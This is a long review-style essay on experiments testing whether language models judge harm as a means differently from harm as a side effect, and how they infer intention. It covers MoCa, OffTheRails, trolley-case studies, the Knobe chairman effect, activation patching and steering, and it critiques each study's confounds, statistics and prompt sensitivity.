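Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers instead of using machine-written stories. The dilemmas include the switch cases of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. For each dilemma, they collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people in the United States and Britain. More than 60% of people called the act permissible in 23 of the dilemmas, and fewer than 40% did in 10. Opinion was divided on the other 29.

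Each story carries labels for up to five factors: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, whether the harm is avoidable, whether the agent benefits, and whether the agent intervenes on the threat or on the victim. According to the paper's main text, two experts annotated the factors, but according to an appendix, the labels for the moral stories came from the original papers and the annotators only marked the passages that supported them.

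These labels are also open to question. In one story, an explosives expert sees a teenager who is about to accidentally set off a charge that would bring a building down on a crowd. The expert can stop him only by dropping a cinderblock on his head, which will kill him. Nie and colleagues label the death as an inevitable means that involves personal force, and 72% of people permitted the act. But the teenager is the source of the danger, and the crowd would be safe if he vanished, whereas the rescue in the loop case requires the man's body. Many people find it easier to justify killing someone who threatens others than killing a bystander, so stories like this one could hide an effect of harm as a means.

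To estimate what each factor does to a verdict, Nie and colleagues used a simple difference called the average marginal component effect. For the role of the harm it is:

Effect = average P("yes") over side-effect stories − average P("yes") over means stories

P("yes") is the probability that the model calls the act permissible. A positive result means the model is more lenient towards side effects. Some of the older models supplied these probabilities, but the chat models, including GPT-4, did not. In a preliminary check, Nie and colleagues found that the chat models gave the same answer every time they repeated a story, so they took one answer per story and scored it as 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for "not sure".

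The formula gives an unbiased estimate only if the factors are assigned to stories at random. The Moral Machine generated its self-driving-car dilemmas at random for this reason, but the stories in MoCa come from experiments with their own designs. Nie and colleagues concede that the estimates may be biased. Suppose a model ignores the role of the harm but is 30 percentage points less likely to permit an act that involves personal force. If 60% of means stories and 20% of side-effect stories involve such force, the formula will give a false 12-point effect of role.

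The dataset contains pairs with this flaw. In one pair about a burning building, from a 2014 paper by Christensen and colleagues, the harm is a means and involves personal force in one version, and is a side effect without it in the other. The average human ratings in the original study were 3.40 and 5.28. A pair from Waldmann and Dieterich's study keeps the point of intervention the same and changes the role of the harm, and its average ratings were 4.74 and 4.85. The two papers may have used different scales, but the contrast suggests how much of an apparent effect of role can come from other differences between versions.

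None of the small models, the two versions of GPT-3.5, or the chat models Claude-v1, ChatGPT and GPT-4 clearly favoured harm as a side effect over harm as a means. Other factors did affect the models' verdicts. Like people, ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to judge harm more harshly when it involved personal force. These two and Claude-v1 were also much more willing than the other models to permit harms that would have happened anyway.

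### Why MoCa could have missed an effect

The number of stories limits what MoCa can detect. In a separate exercise, Nie and colleagues used 48 passages labelled for causal role, of which 30 had the more common label and 18 had the other. If the main comparison used groups of about this size, with one yes-or-no answer per story and about half of the answers yes, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 29 percentage points either side of the estimate. People's verdicts on the closest trolley pair differ by between zero and about 16 points. A model that answered as people do would therefore usually have shown no clear effect.

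A yes-or-no answer can also hide a shift in a model's probabilities, especially if the model gives nearly the same answer to everything. When Nie and colleagues read a sample of the models' explanations, Claude-v1, ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed to follow fixed principles and always choose the passive course, even when acting would have saved more people. If a model refuses to sacrifice anyone in either kind of story, its answers can't reveal any effect of the harm's role.

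Some of the models may also have failed to recognise the role of the harm. In the labelling exercise, the researchers told the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 which factor a short passage concerned and asked it to choose between two labels, such as "personal" and "impersonal" for force. It was right about personal force 72.9% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the more common label. It was right about causal role only 57.9% of the time, below the 62.5% that the same strategy would score. A model that can't identify when harm is a means is unlikely to judge it differently for that reason. Nie and colleagues did not test GPT-4 this way, so its lack of a clear preference could have another cause.

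A model's general agreement with people is little evidence of how it treats the role of the harm. GPT-4 had the highest score on the moral stories, matching people's yes, no or ambiguous verdict 41.9% of the time, but always answering "ambiguous" would match their verdict on 29 of the 62 stories, or 47%. GPT-4 did better at ranking the stories on which people had a clear opinion, scoring 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

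Small additions to the prompt also changed the results. Nie and colleagues had text-davinci-002 answer as various invented characters, and its agreement with people ranged from 18.5% as "an anti-vaccine activist" to 37.1% as "a really cool guy". Because descriptions with no obvious bearing on trolley problems can change agreement this much, a tester needs to try several wordings of each story before attributing a small shift to the role of the harm.

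### One model in three tests

GPT-4's snapshot of June 2023 took part in all three tests, which makes their results easier to compare.

| Test | Stories | Answers recorded | Permissibility when the harm is a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffTheRails pilot, 2023 | Written by GPT-4, with worse harms in the means stories | Ratings from 1 to 5 at temperature 0 | 0.05 points lower, not distinguishable from zero |
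| MoCa, 2023 | Published dilemmas | One answer per story: yes, no or not sure | No clear difference |
| OffTheRails, 2024 | Written by GPT-4, with mild and balanced harms | Ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over 20 answers | Lower |

These results don't contradict each other. The 2024 test was the only one that both balanced the severity of the harms and averaged many graded answers, so it had the best chance of detecting a small shift. It provides the best evidence that a language model's verdicts respond to the role of the harm. But its stories used the phrase "as a means to", so the shift could have been a response to that wording rather than to the role itself.

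All the models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since released several generations of more capable ones, so the results don't show how models from 2025 or 2026 would answer. The objections to the stories still apply to any model. The researchers have published the materials for both projects, so anyone can test a newer model on the stories, but the result could easily mislead. A model that reasoned carefully about the park might conclude that closing it does nothing for the facilities, and might then give both versions the same rating. On OffTheRails this would look like insensitivity to the role of the harm, even though the model had identified that role more accurately than the label.

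A new test would also need far more than ten scenarios. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the test would need about 1,900 independent ratings of each kind of story to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 points. Asking a model about the same ten scenarios thousands of times would not produce independent ratings, because repetition averages out the randomness in the model's sampling but not the peculiarities of those scenarios.

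## Language models on trolley cases and what else differs between them

Recent language models usually endorse throwing the switch but reject pushing the man. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tested eight models from different companies on both cases. Seven endorsed throwing the switch: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. Of these, all but Gemini rejected the push. Gemini accepted it because the same number of lives was at stake. The eighth model, Mistral Medium 3.1, declined to choose in either case.

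The doctrine of double effect would predict that gap, since the harm is a means only in the footbridge case. But as Neuman and colleagues note, the push also adds personal force. The two cases differ in several other ways too, and any of them could produce the gap in a model whose verdicts don't depend on whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

Other studies found a similar gap. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fairly small models, with 4 to 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All ten pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs, but when saving the five meant pushing the man, nine of them left him alone in more than half of the runs. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi and colleagues, 2026) offered ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a choice between pushing, switching and doing nothing, and both chose the switch. When asked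 only about the push, both said no, whereas 36% of the Iranian participants in an earlier study had said yes.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the wording. *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reported that o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, endorsed sacrificing one person more often than GPT-4o did. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test in March 2026 on four OpenAI models and then varied the prompt. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" One variant described the scenario instead of naming it. Another kept the name but asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers out of 100 for each prompt, with the switch case first and the footbridge case second.

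| Model and release | Named, "Should I?" | Described, "Should I?" | Named, "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 14 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 100 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 53 |
| o3, April 2025 | 86 / 5 | 94 / 43 | 97 / 9 |

People's approval falls by 30 to 78 percentage points from the switch case to the footbridge case. GPT-4o mini's approval falls by 100 points with one wording and 8 with another. The drop for o3 is 88 points with the permissibility question and 51 with the described scenario, while the drops for o3-mini are 47 and 29. The drop varies too much with the prompt for a single number to describe any of these models except GPT-4o, and even GPT-4o's drop shrinks to 14 points on the original prompt.

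Nobody in this study combined a described scenario with the permissibility question, which would have come closest to the way psychologists ask people.

### Personal force

People object more to pushing someone than to dropping him through a trapdoor, even when his body stops the trolley in both cases. Models may have learned the same objection from human writing, or safety training may have taught them to avoid choosing violent acts.

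Singh and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their benchmark contains 90 dilemmas, and in some runs they gave the model a ranked list of rules and told it to follow them strictly. One list ranked minimising harm to humans first, which requires sacrificing one person to save five. Models generally complied in the switch case, but in the footbridge case nine of the ten models chose inaction in more than half of their runs. Compliance fell sharply when the same list required throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for his organs.

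In the lifeboat case, if the person at risk vanished, the boat would be light enough and the others would live, so by Thomson's test his death is a side effect. Models still refused, which suggests that they were reacting to the violence of the act. A defender of the doctrine could reply that, by the test of fixing an outcome in advance, the agent does intend to get the person out of the boat.

Without any list in the prompt, every model except Llama 3.1 8B, nine of the ten, gave answers that scored highest on a list that ranks avoiding direct physical harm above minimising total harm. However, Singh and colleagues warn that scores on different lists are not comparable, because some lists are easier to satisfy by default. Pushing a man off a bridge also counts as "direct physical harm" whether or not his body is needed to stop the trolley, so a model could follow that rule perfectly without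 distinguishing means from side effects.

Barabadi and colleagues come closer to separating the two, though they did not set out to. Several of their scenarios offer a more direct and a less direct way of causing harm, and the models rated each from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). The researchers label the options only as direct and indirect, but Thomson's test also classifies each harm as a means or a side effect.

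| Scenario | More direct option | Less direct option | ChatGPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Take a comatose patient's organs (means) | Give an elderly woman's place to others (side effect) | 1 against 4 | 2 against 5 |
| Ventilator | Take a young man off it (side effect) | Share it, so that he slowly loses oxygen (side effect) | 2 against 4 | 4 against 5 |
| Company | Shoot an employee to satisfy smugglers (means) | Hand the employee over to them (means) | 1 against 2 | 2 against 3 |
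| Torture | Torture a kidnapper for information (means) | Use poison gas on him for it (means) | 1 against 2 | 2 against 2 |

In the last three scenarios, the role of the harm stays the same, and the more direct option scores one point lower on average, so directness alone can shift these models' ratings. In the intensive care scenario, where the harm's role also changes, the difference is three points for both models.

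The extra two points may have causes other than the role of the harm. Taking organs from a living patient is also a crime and a famous taboo in medicine, whereas deciding who gets a bed is part of running a hospital. With two models and a handful of ratings, the difference is at most a hint that the role of the harm matters.

Comparing the footbridge case with a trapdoor version would isolate the effect of personal force, because the man's body is still needed to stop the trolley but nobody pushes him. If a model rejects pushing the man but accepts dropping him through a trapdoor, personal force explains much of its original verdict. These studies report no such comparison.

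### Recall of a famous case

A model can give the usual answers to the switch and footbridge cases without reasoning about them, because its training text contains many discussions in which people divert the trolley and refuse to push the man. Neuman and colleagues found that the models they tested readily recognised the standard dilemmas and the related philosophy, and warn that such cases may prompt well-rehearsed summaries.

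Himmelreich's scenarios test part of this worry by describing the footbridge case instead of naming it. This raised approval of the push from 5% to 43% in o3 and from 2% to 71% in o3-mini. Some of that rise came from fewer refusals, but o3-mini also went from six "no" answers for every "yes" to more than two "yes" answers for every "no". Naming the case therefore affects the answers. The description can't rule out recall, however, because a runaway trolley, five people and a large man on a bridge are recognisable without the name.

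Changing the setting helps more, if the new setting is not also famous. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen their trolley cases in training, and they consider their medical and resource dilemmas a partial remedy. But the case of the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five is almost as well known to philosophers as the trolley.

Recall could also hide a real sensitivity to means, because a model might repeat Thomson's view of the loop case, that the bystander may turn the trolley. To remove this confound, a tester needs an unfamiliar story with the same structure. Altering the famous story so that the standard answer no longer fits would also help. For example, a heavy barrier could be added behind the man, so that the trolley would stop without him.

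### Refusals counted as "no"

Some models decline to answer the footbridge case far more often than the switch case. Himmelreich put the original prompt to each model 1,000 times. o3-mini endorsed throwing the switch every time, but when asked about the push, it refused to answer 885 times, answered no 81 times and answered yes 34 times. Counting refusals as "no" would mean it rejected the push 97% of the time, compared with 70% among its clear answers.

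Excluding refusals can turn a minority into a majority. When the prompt described the footbridge case, o3 gave 43 "yes" answers, 27 "no" answers and 30 refusals, so it approved of the push in 43% of all replies but in 61% of its clear answers.

Refusals can also make the gap look smaller. GPT-4o gave no clear answer to the original switch question in nearly half of 1,000 replies, some of which opened with an apology before discussing the dilemma at length. Only 30% of its replies were a clear "yes". Counting the rest as rejections would make it look as if GPT-4o rejected throwing the switch, but it endorsed the act every time when the prompt described the scenario. Himmelreich concludes that the phrase "Should I" had triggered a safety response.

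In the data from Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 28 of o1-mini's replies to the footbridge case treated the question as a real crisis and pointed the user to mental health services. None of its replies to the switch case did this. Such a reply reflects something about pushing a person off a bridge, but it is not a judgment that the push would be wrong.

Singh and colleagues counted each refusal as a choice to do nothing, reasoning that inaction has foreseeable consequences. Nine of their models refused less than 2.6% of the time across the whole benchmark, so refusals probably explain little of those models' reluctance to push. The tenth, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19% of the time, which makes its choices harder to interpret.

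The simplest remedy is to report "yes", "no" and refusal separately for each case. If both versions in a pair describe the same physical act, they should also draw similar numbers of refusals. If they do not, the difference in refusals needs explaining.

### Inaction and the word "no"

In both trolley cases, someone who does nothing lets five people die, so a model with a general preference for inaction would reject both acts. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Singh and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that training a model to be a chatbot can produce this bias. Cheung and colleagues also reported a bias towards answering "no", which is a separate problem because "no" means inaction only when the question is whether to act.

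Neither bias alone can explain the whole gap. If a model's preference for inaction lowered its approval by the same amount in both cases, the gap would not change. Most of the models in these studies also nearly always chose to act in the switch case when they gave a clear answer, although GPT-4o did not on the original prompt. ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated doing nothing as immoral in most of the scenarios Barabadi and colleagues gave them.

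A bias may have more influence on a close decision. If a model is almost certain that throwing the switch is right but undecided about the push, a mild bias toward inaction would barely affect its answer about the switch but could decide its answer about the push.

A tester can correct for a preference for "yes" or "no" by asking the question both ways. Let *a* be the share of "yes" answers to "Is it permissible to push him?" and *c* the share of "yes" answers to "Is it wrong to push him?" If a bias towards "no" reduces both shares by the same amount, it cancels out in:

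Approval = (*a* + 1 − *c*) / 2

Suppose a model says yes 30% of the time to each question. Its answers to the first question alone suggest that it mostly condemns the push, but the formula gives 50% approval and a 20-point bias towards "no".

Himmelreich ran a check of this kind on the switch case. He reversed the question to "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and offered the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". o3-mini passed, with its answers changing from 100% "yes" to 100% "no". GPT-4o mini answered "yes" 100% of the time to the original question and 91% of the time to the reversed one, so most of its answers to the two questions were contradictory. The formula gives it an approval rate of about 55% for pulling the lever, not 100%.

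GPT-4o erred in the other direction. Of its 31 clear answers to the original question, 14 favoured pulling the lever. When the question was reversed, 55 of 56 did. The model may have been biased towards answering "no", or the longer answers may have made the choice clearer.

Himmelreich's data include no such check for the footbridge case, so it is unclear how much of the models' rejection of the push comes from a preference for the word "no". The check also cannot remove the effect of a preference for inaction, because refusing to push is inaction however the question is phrased. Comparing two stories that both require the agent to throw a switch would remove that effect.

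### Labels, order and small changes of meaning

GPT-4o mini mostly gave the same answer to the reversed question, even though the word "NOT" had turned it into its opposite. A model could also fail to register the few words that separate any closely matched pair of cases, such as the loop and man-in-front cases.

Models can also react to changes that don't affect a dilemma's meaning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas about self-driving cars with two outcomes to choose between. They changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B changed 53% of its answers, Mistral 7B 38%, Llama 3 8B 36% and Llama 3.1 70B 20%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest changed the fewest answers, so newer models may do better.

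A model's preference for an option's label can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study had always used one label for acting and the other for not acting, so a model that favoured one label would have seemed to hold a view about intervention. The remedy is to shuffle the labels, as Singh and colleagues did for every run.

The order of the answer options had a more limited effect in the trolley cases. When Himmelreich asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", o3-mini's refusals in the footbridge case fell from 86% to 52% and its "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. Its "yes" answers, which favored pushing, stayed at 2%.

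Even an identical prompt can give different results on different days. Himmelreich put the original switch question to the same version of GPT-4o on 5 March and 14 March 2026, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. The rate was stable within each session. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. The drop is as large as the largest gap between the loop and man-in-front cases in people's answers, so anyone who tested the two cases a week apart could mistake such a change for a moral distinction. Mixing the two cases in the same session avoids this.

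### The missing loop case

The loop case would remove several of these confounds, but none of the trolley studies above reports results for it. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of them, with 14 models and 27 scenarios. Every scenario asks whether to pull a lever, so none involves personal force. But the study varies who or what is at stake, including lobsters, a best friend and the *Mona Lisa*, and does not compare deaths that are a means to the rescue with deaths that are a side effect of it.

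If the tester compares the loop case with the man-in-front case and asks the same question about both, neither personal force nor a constant preference for inaction or for "no" can explain a difference between the verdicts. A difference that persisted across shuffled labels and several wordings would be much better evidence of sensitivity to means than the footbridge gap.

In the basic switch case, every model that Ding and colleagues tested pulled the lever, and all of them did so again when it killed four people to save five. Models this willing to pull levers might approve of both the loop and man-in-front cases every time, and the tester would then need ratings or probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers to detect a difference between them.

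The tester should also avoid trolley cases. In one alternative, toxic gas is flowing towards a room with five people in it. An engineer can divert it through a corridor that leads back to the same room, but one worker is in the corridor. In the first version, an alarm seals the room when it detects that someone has collapsed, so the five live only because the gas makes the worker collapse. In the second version, the alarm detects the gas itself and would seal the room even if the corridor were empty. The engineer does the same thing in both versions, and the worker dies in both.

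This pair also reduces the closeness problem. The plan requires the collapse, which is already a serious injury, so it would be hard to argue that the engineer intends only something harmless. The tester would still need many such stories.

In a separate conversation, the tester could ask the model whether the five would have survived if the corridor had been empty. If the model answers wrongly, it has missed the difference between the versions, and its equal verdicts are not evidence of how it views harm as a means. If it answers correctly and still permits both acts equally often, it has at least noticed the difference, and its verdicts agree with Thomson's.

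## Whether the verdicts depend on inferred intention

A language model could condemn harm as a means more often than harm as a side effect without estimating what anybody intended. It might react to the phrase "as a means to", or to the fact that the rescue depends on somebody being hit. Changing the role of the harm can't reveal whether inferred intention is at work, because at least three causal structures predict the same change in the answers:

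- Intention first: the role of the harm changes the model's estimate of what the agent intended, and that estimate changes the verdict. The 2015 Bayesian model of human judgment works this way.
- Separate effects: the role of the harm changes the estimate of intention and the verdict independently, and neither affects the other.
- Verdict first: the role of the harm changes the verdict, and the model then calls the harm intended because it disapproves of the act.

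If side-effect stories averaged 3.5 for permissibility and 2 for intention on a five-point scale, and means stories averaged 3 for both, three causal explanations would fit. Making the harm a means could raise inferred intention by one point, which in turn lowers permissibility by half a point. It could also change each rating separately. Or it could lower permissibility by half a point, and that disapproval could then raise inferred intention by one point. All three explanations produce the same averages and a negative correlation between the two ratings.

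Fränken and colleagues found such a correlation in people's ratings of the OffTheRails stories, and a weaker one in those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The correlation fits all three structures, because the role of the harm and its evitability each shifted permissibility and intention ratings in opposite directions. That would produce a correlation whether or not either rating influenced the other. The weaker correlation in the models isn't evidence against intention first, because the models often gave the neutral or the lowest intention rating, and so little spread in the ratings limits how strongly they can correlate with anything.

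A tester could check whether a harm's role as a means or a side effect still predicts permissibility among stories with the same intention rating. It should not if the role affects the verdict only through inferred intention. This test works only if the ratings accurately measure the model's estimate of intention. If a model sometimes gives the midpoint to avoid answering, adjusting for its ratings removes only part of the effect that runs through intention, and the remainder looks like a direct effect of the role.

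In the 2024 study, people's permissibility ratings fell by about half a point for each point that their intention ratings rose. In the 2023 pilot, GPT-4's intention ratings rose by 0.85 points, so at the human rate its permissibility ratings should have fallen by roughly 0.40. They fell by only 0.05, and the largest fall within the published interval is 0.29. Intention may therefore have affected GPT-4's verdicts less than it affected people's, but the evidence is weak because the true rise in GPT-4's intention ratings could have been as small as 0.35.

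### Separating the three structures

A better test changes what an observer can infer about the agent without changing the role of the harm. Suppose Hank can save the five with either of two switches. Each sends the trolley onto a different side track with one man on it, and the man on the far switch's track once got Hank fired. In one version, Hank is standing beside the far switch and throws it. In the other, he is standing beside the near switch, has plenty of time, and runs past it to throw the far one.

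In both versions, the same man dies, the five live, and their rescue doesn't depend on his death. But a well-meaning agent would have no reason to run to the far switch. Under the 2015 model's assumptions, without noise, the run raises the probability that the agent intended harm from about 0.05 to 1 and lowers predicted permissibility from 0.84 to 0.16. The story never uses the word "intend", so a language model can't get the answer from a loaded phrase.

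A second test changes the side effect from bad to good and keeps the agent's plan and attitude the same. Because the agent's aims don't change, this tests for the verdict-first structure.

| Structure | The harm becomes a means | Hank runs past the near switch | The side effect becomes good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention first | Intention up, permissibility down | Intention up, permissibility down | Intention unchanged |
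| Separate effects | Intention up, permissibility down | Intention up, permissibility unchanged | Intention unchanged |
| Verdict first | Intention up, permissibility down | Neither changes | Intention down |

A judge could combine these pure forms, as people seem to. In the experiment by Levine and colleagues, fewer people judged the same act permissible after learning that the agent meant to kill, so intention affected their verdicts. The side-effect effect suggests that people's moral verdicts also affect their judgments of intention.

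### The chairman and the environment

In Joshua Knobe's original experiment, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

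*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reports that 82% of Knobe's participants said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Large multinational teams have since replicated the result. By the node test, the chairman intends neither outcome, because he would start the programme for the profit regardless of its effect on the environment.

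We would expect this result if disapproval shapes judgments of intention. But the badness of the outcome could also affect those judgments directly, without people first judging the act. Many researchers think that moral disapproval distorts people's use of a concept that is not itself moral, but Knobe has argued that the effect is not a bias.

Almeida and colleagues gave both stories to four models from 2023: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b. They collected 100 answers from each and discarded 13 invalid ones. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude always answered that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and never that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2 showed the same pattern less strongly, with an association of 0.39 compared with 1 for the other three.

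A gap of 100 percentage points is much larger than the human gap of 59, but it may overstate how differently the models treated the two stories. People's answers vary partly because people differ, and a hundred samples from one model do not reproduce that variety.

The blame and praise ratings fit poorly with the idea that stronger disapproval produces stronger judgments of intention. Before asking about intention, the researchers had each model rate how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6. Claude's ratings differed much less between the two stories than the other models' did, and it gave a 3 every time he helped the environment. Yet its answers about intention were as extreme as GPT-4's. A yes-or-no question could hide the difference in disapproval, since modest disapproval may be enough to produce a yes.

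Each model had also assigned blame or praise before it was asked about intention, so it may have chosen an answer that fitted its verdict. A tester could avoid this by asking each question in a separate conversation. The chairman is one of the best-known characters in experimental philosophy, so a model may simply have learned how people usually answer.

### What fine-tuning changes

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a wider set of stories and studied how models acquire the effect. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, with fine-tuned versions of the same models, which were trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

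The 80 scenarios all follow one pattern. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The side effect is harmful in half of the scenarios and helpful in the other half. Each model answered the full set 283 times, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.15.

| Who rated | Pretrained: harmful, helpful | Gap | Fine-tuned: harmful, helpful | Gap |
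|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59, 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15, 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61, 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06, 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76, 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92, 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83, 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83, 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people in an earlier study rated how intentional the side effects were in 20 of the scenarios. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a gap of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues treat this only as a qualitative reference point. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models had smaller gaps than people, partly because they also rated helpful side effects as quite intentional. Gemma-2-27B's gap was almost twice the human one. Two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, had no gap before fine-tuning and gaps of 1.70 and 3.08 afterwards.

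Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text already contains the human asymmetry, but that a model gives consistent judgments of this kind only after fine-tuning. Alternatively, the pretrained models' ratings may depend little on the story. All their ratings in the table lie between 3.5 and 5.6, near the middle of the scale, which fits this explanation. Such models would show no gap on any question. A useful control would be to ask whether Bill *knew* that the gadget would kill babies. If pretrained models can't separate stories where he knew from stories where he did not, the absence of a side-effect effect is little evidence of how they treat intention.

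To locate the effect inside the fine-tuned models, Raimondi and colleagues replaced some of the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The researchers ran a story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's activations from the same layer, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation. They repeated this for every layer. Replacing the activations at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

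They conclude that the effect is localised in specific layers and that patching one critical layer removes it. But as their algorithm is written, the substituted activations carry the results of every pretrained layer below the patch, so a patch at layer 15 discards all the fine-tuned computation up to that point. The result shows only that the fine-tuned upper layers can't produce the gap from pretrained input, not that the gap arises in one layer.

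The patched Mistral model's scores on other tests also moved toward those of the pretrained version. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, its score fell from 56% to 46%, compared with 43% for the pretrained version. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its score rose from 53% to 59%, matching the pretrained version. Raimondi and colleagues report only minor losses of around 1%, but that figure averages rises and falls across four tests. So the patch may have removed the side-effect effect along with much else that Mistral learned in fine-tuning.

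### What the effect would do to a verdict

Raimondi and colleagues show that whether an outcome is good or bad changes how intentional these models call it, even when the agent's knowledge and indifference stay the same. But they collected no permissibility verdicts, so their results can't show whether disapproval of the act comes before the judgment of intention.

If a model's estimate of intention also affected its verdicts, bad outcomes would count twice, once because they are bad and again because their badness makes them seem intended. The second effect could be large. In the 2015 formula, raising the probability of intended harm from 0.05 to 0.82 would lower permissibility by 66 percentage points. The 0.82 is the share of people who said the chairman acted intentionally, not the probability that he aimed to cause harm, so the example only illustrates how sensitive the formula is.

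The effect could also hide the distinction between means and side effects. Gemma-2-27B rates harmful side effects at 9.83 out of 10, so harm as a means can score at most 0.17 points higher. If its verdicts depended on this rating, it would condemn both kinds of harm almost equally. The fine-tuned Llama model rates harmful side effects at 8.15, which leaves more room for a difference.

This problem may be smaller when a tester asks whether Hank threw the switch *in order to* kill the man, rather than whether he killed him intentionally. The tester can compare the questions by asking both about versions of the same stories with good and bad side effects. If only the "intentionally" answers change between versions, the "in order to" answers are the better measure of inferred intention.

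### Steering a model's representation of intention

The surest way to test whether a model's estimate of intention affects its verdict would be to change the estimate inside the model without changing the story. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) attempted something close to this for judgments of responsibility and blame. They considered five factors: intention, foreknowledge, whether the agent acted freely, whether he could have prevented the outcome, and whether he had a duty to prevent it.

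In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings. He does not know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows but chooses that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame separately as none, low, medium or high. Two psychologists answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the 7,639 on which both agreed.

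Yu and colleagues use "intention" more narrowly than the doctrine of double effect does. They count an agent as having it if he deliberately performed the *action*, whether or not he wanted the result. Hank deliberately throws the switch in both the switch case and the loop case, and he foresees the death in both. His intention and foreknowledge are therefore the same in both cases, so a model could represent these two factors perfectly and still miss the difference between a means and a side effect.

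The researchers first tested whether five small open models represent the factors. For each factor and layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the factor from the model's activations. They tested the probes on kinds of story that were not in the probes' training data, at least for the constructed vignettes. The probes for intention and duty approached 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and in two Qwen3 models from 2025, compared with 50% for guessing. Foreknowledge was harder to predict, especially in the two smallest models.

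A probe also supplies a direction in which to push the activations. If h is the model's activation vector just before it gives its answer, the edited version is:

h′ = h + ηαv

Here v is the direction for the factor, α is the strength of the push, and η is +1 to strengthen the factor or −1 to weaken it. More of any factor, including intention, should raise responsibility and blame. Yu and colleagues pushed both ways unless the answer was already at one end of the scale. An edit succeeded on a question only if every push moved the answer as predicted. A factor passed at a given layer only if its edits succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions, and also did so in comparison with pushes in a random direction and pushes based on scrambled labels.

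Intention and duty passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at layers 60% and 80% of the way through the network. Foreknowledge passed for both judgments in the two Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models.

Whether the edits moved intention separately from foreknowledge depends on how one measures the separation. Before using a direction, Yu and colleagues removed the part that overlapped with the probes for the other four factors. The remaining intention direction is nearly at right angles to the foreknowledge probe. Adding it to the activations therefore hardly changes that probe's reading at that layer, so by this measure the edits did move intention separately.

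But the probe may not capture everything the model represents about foreknowledge, and later layers could turn the edit into a change in both factors. Yu and colleagues say that the method does not show that the factors are completely independent. The factors also tend to occur together in stories, which makes it hard for any probe to learn one alone.

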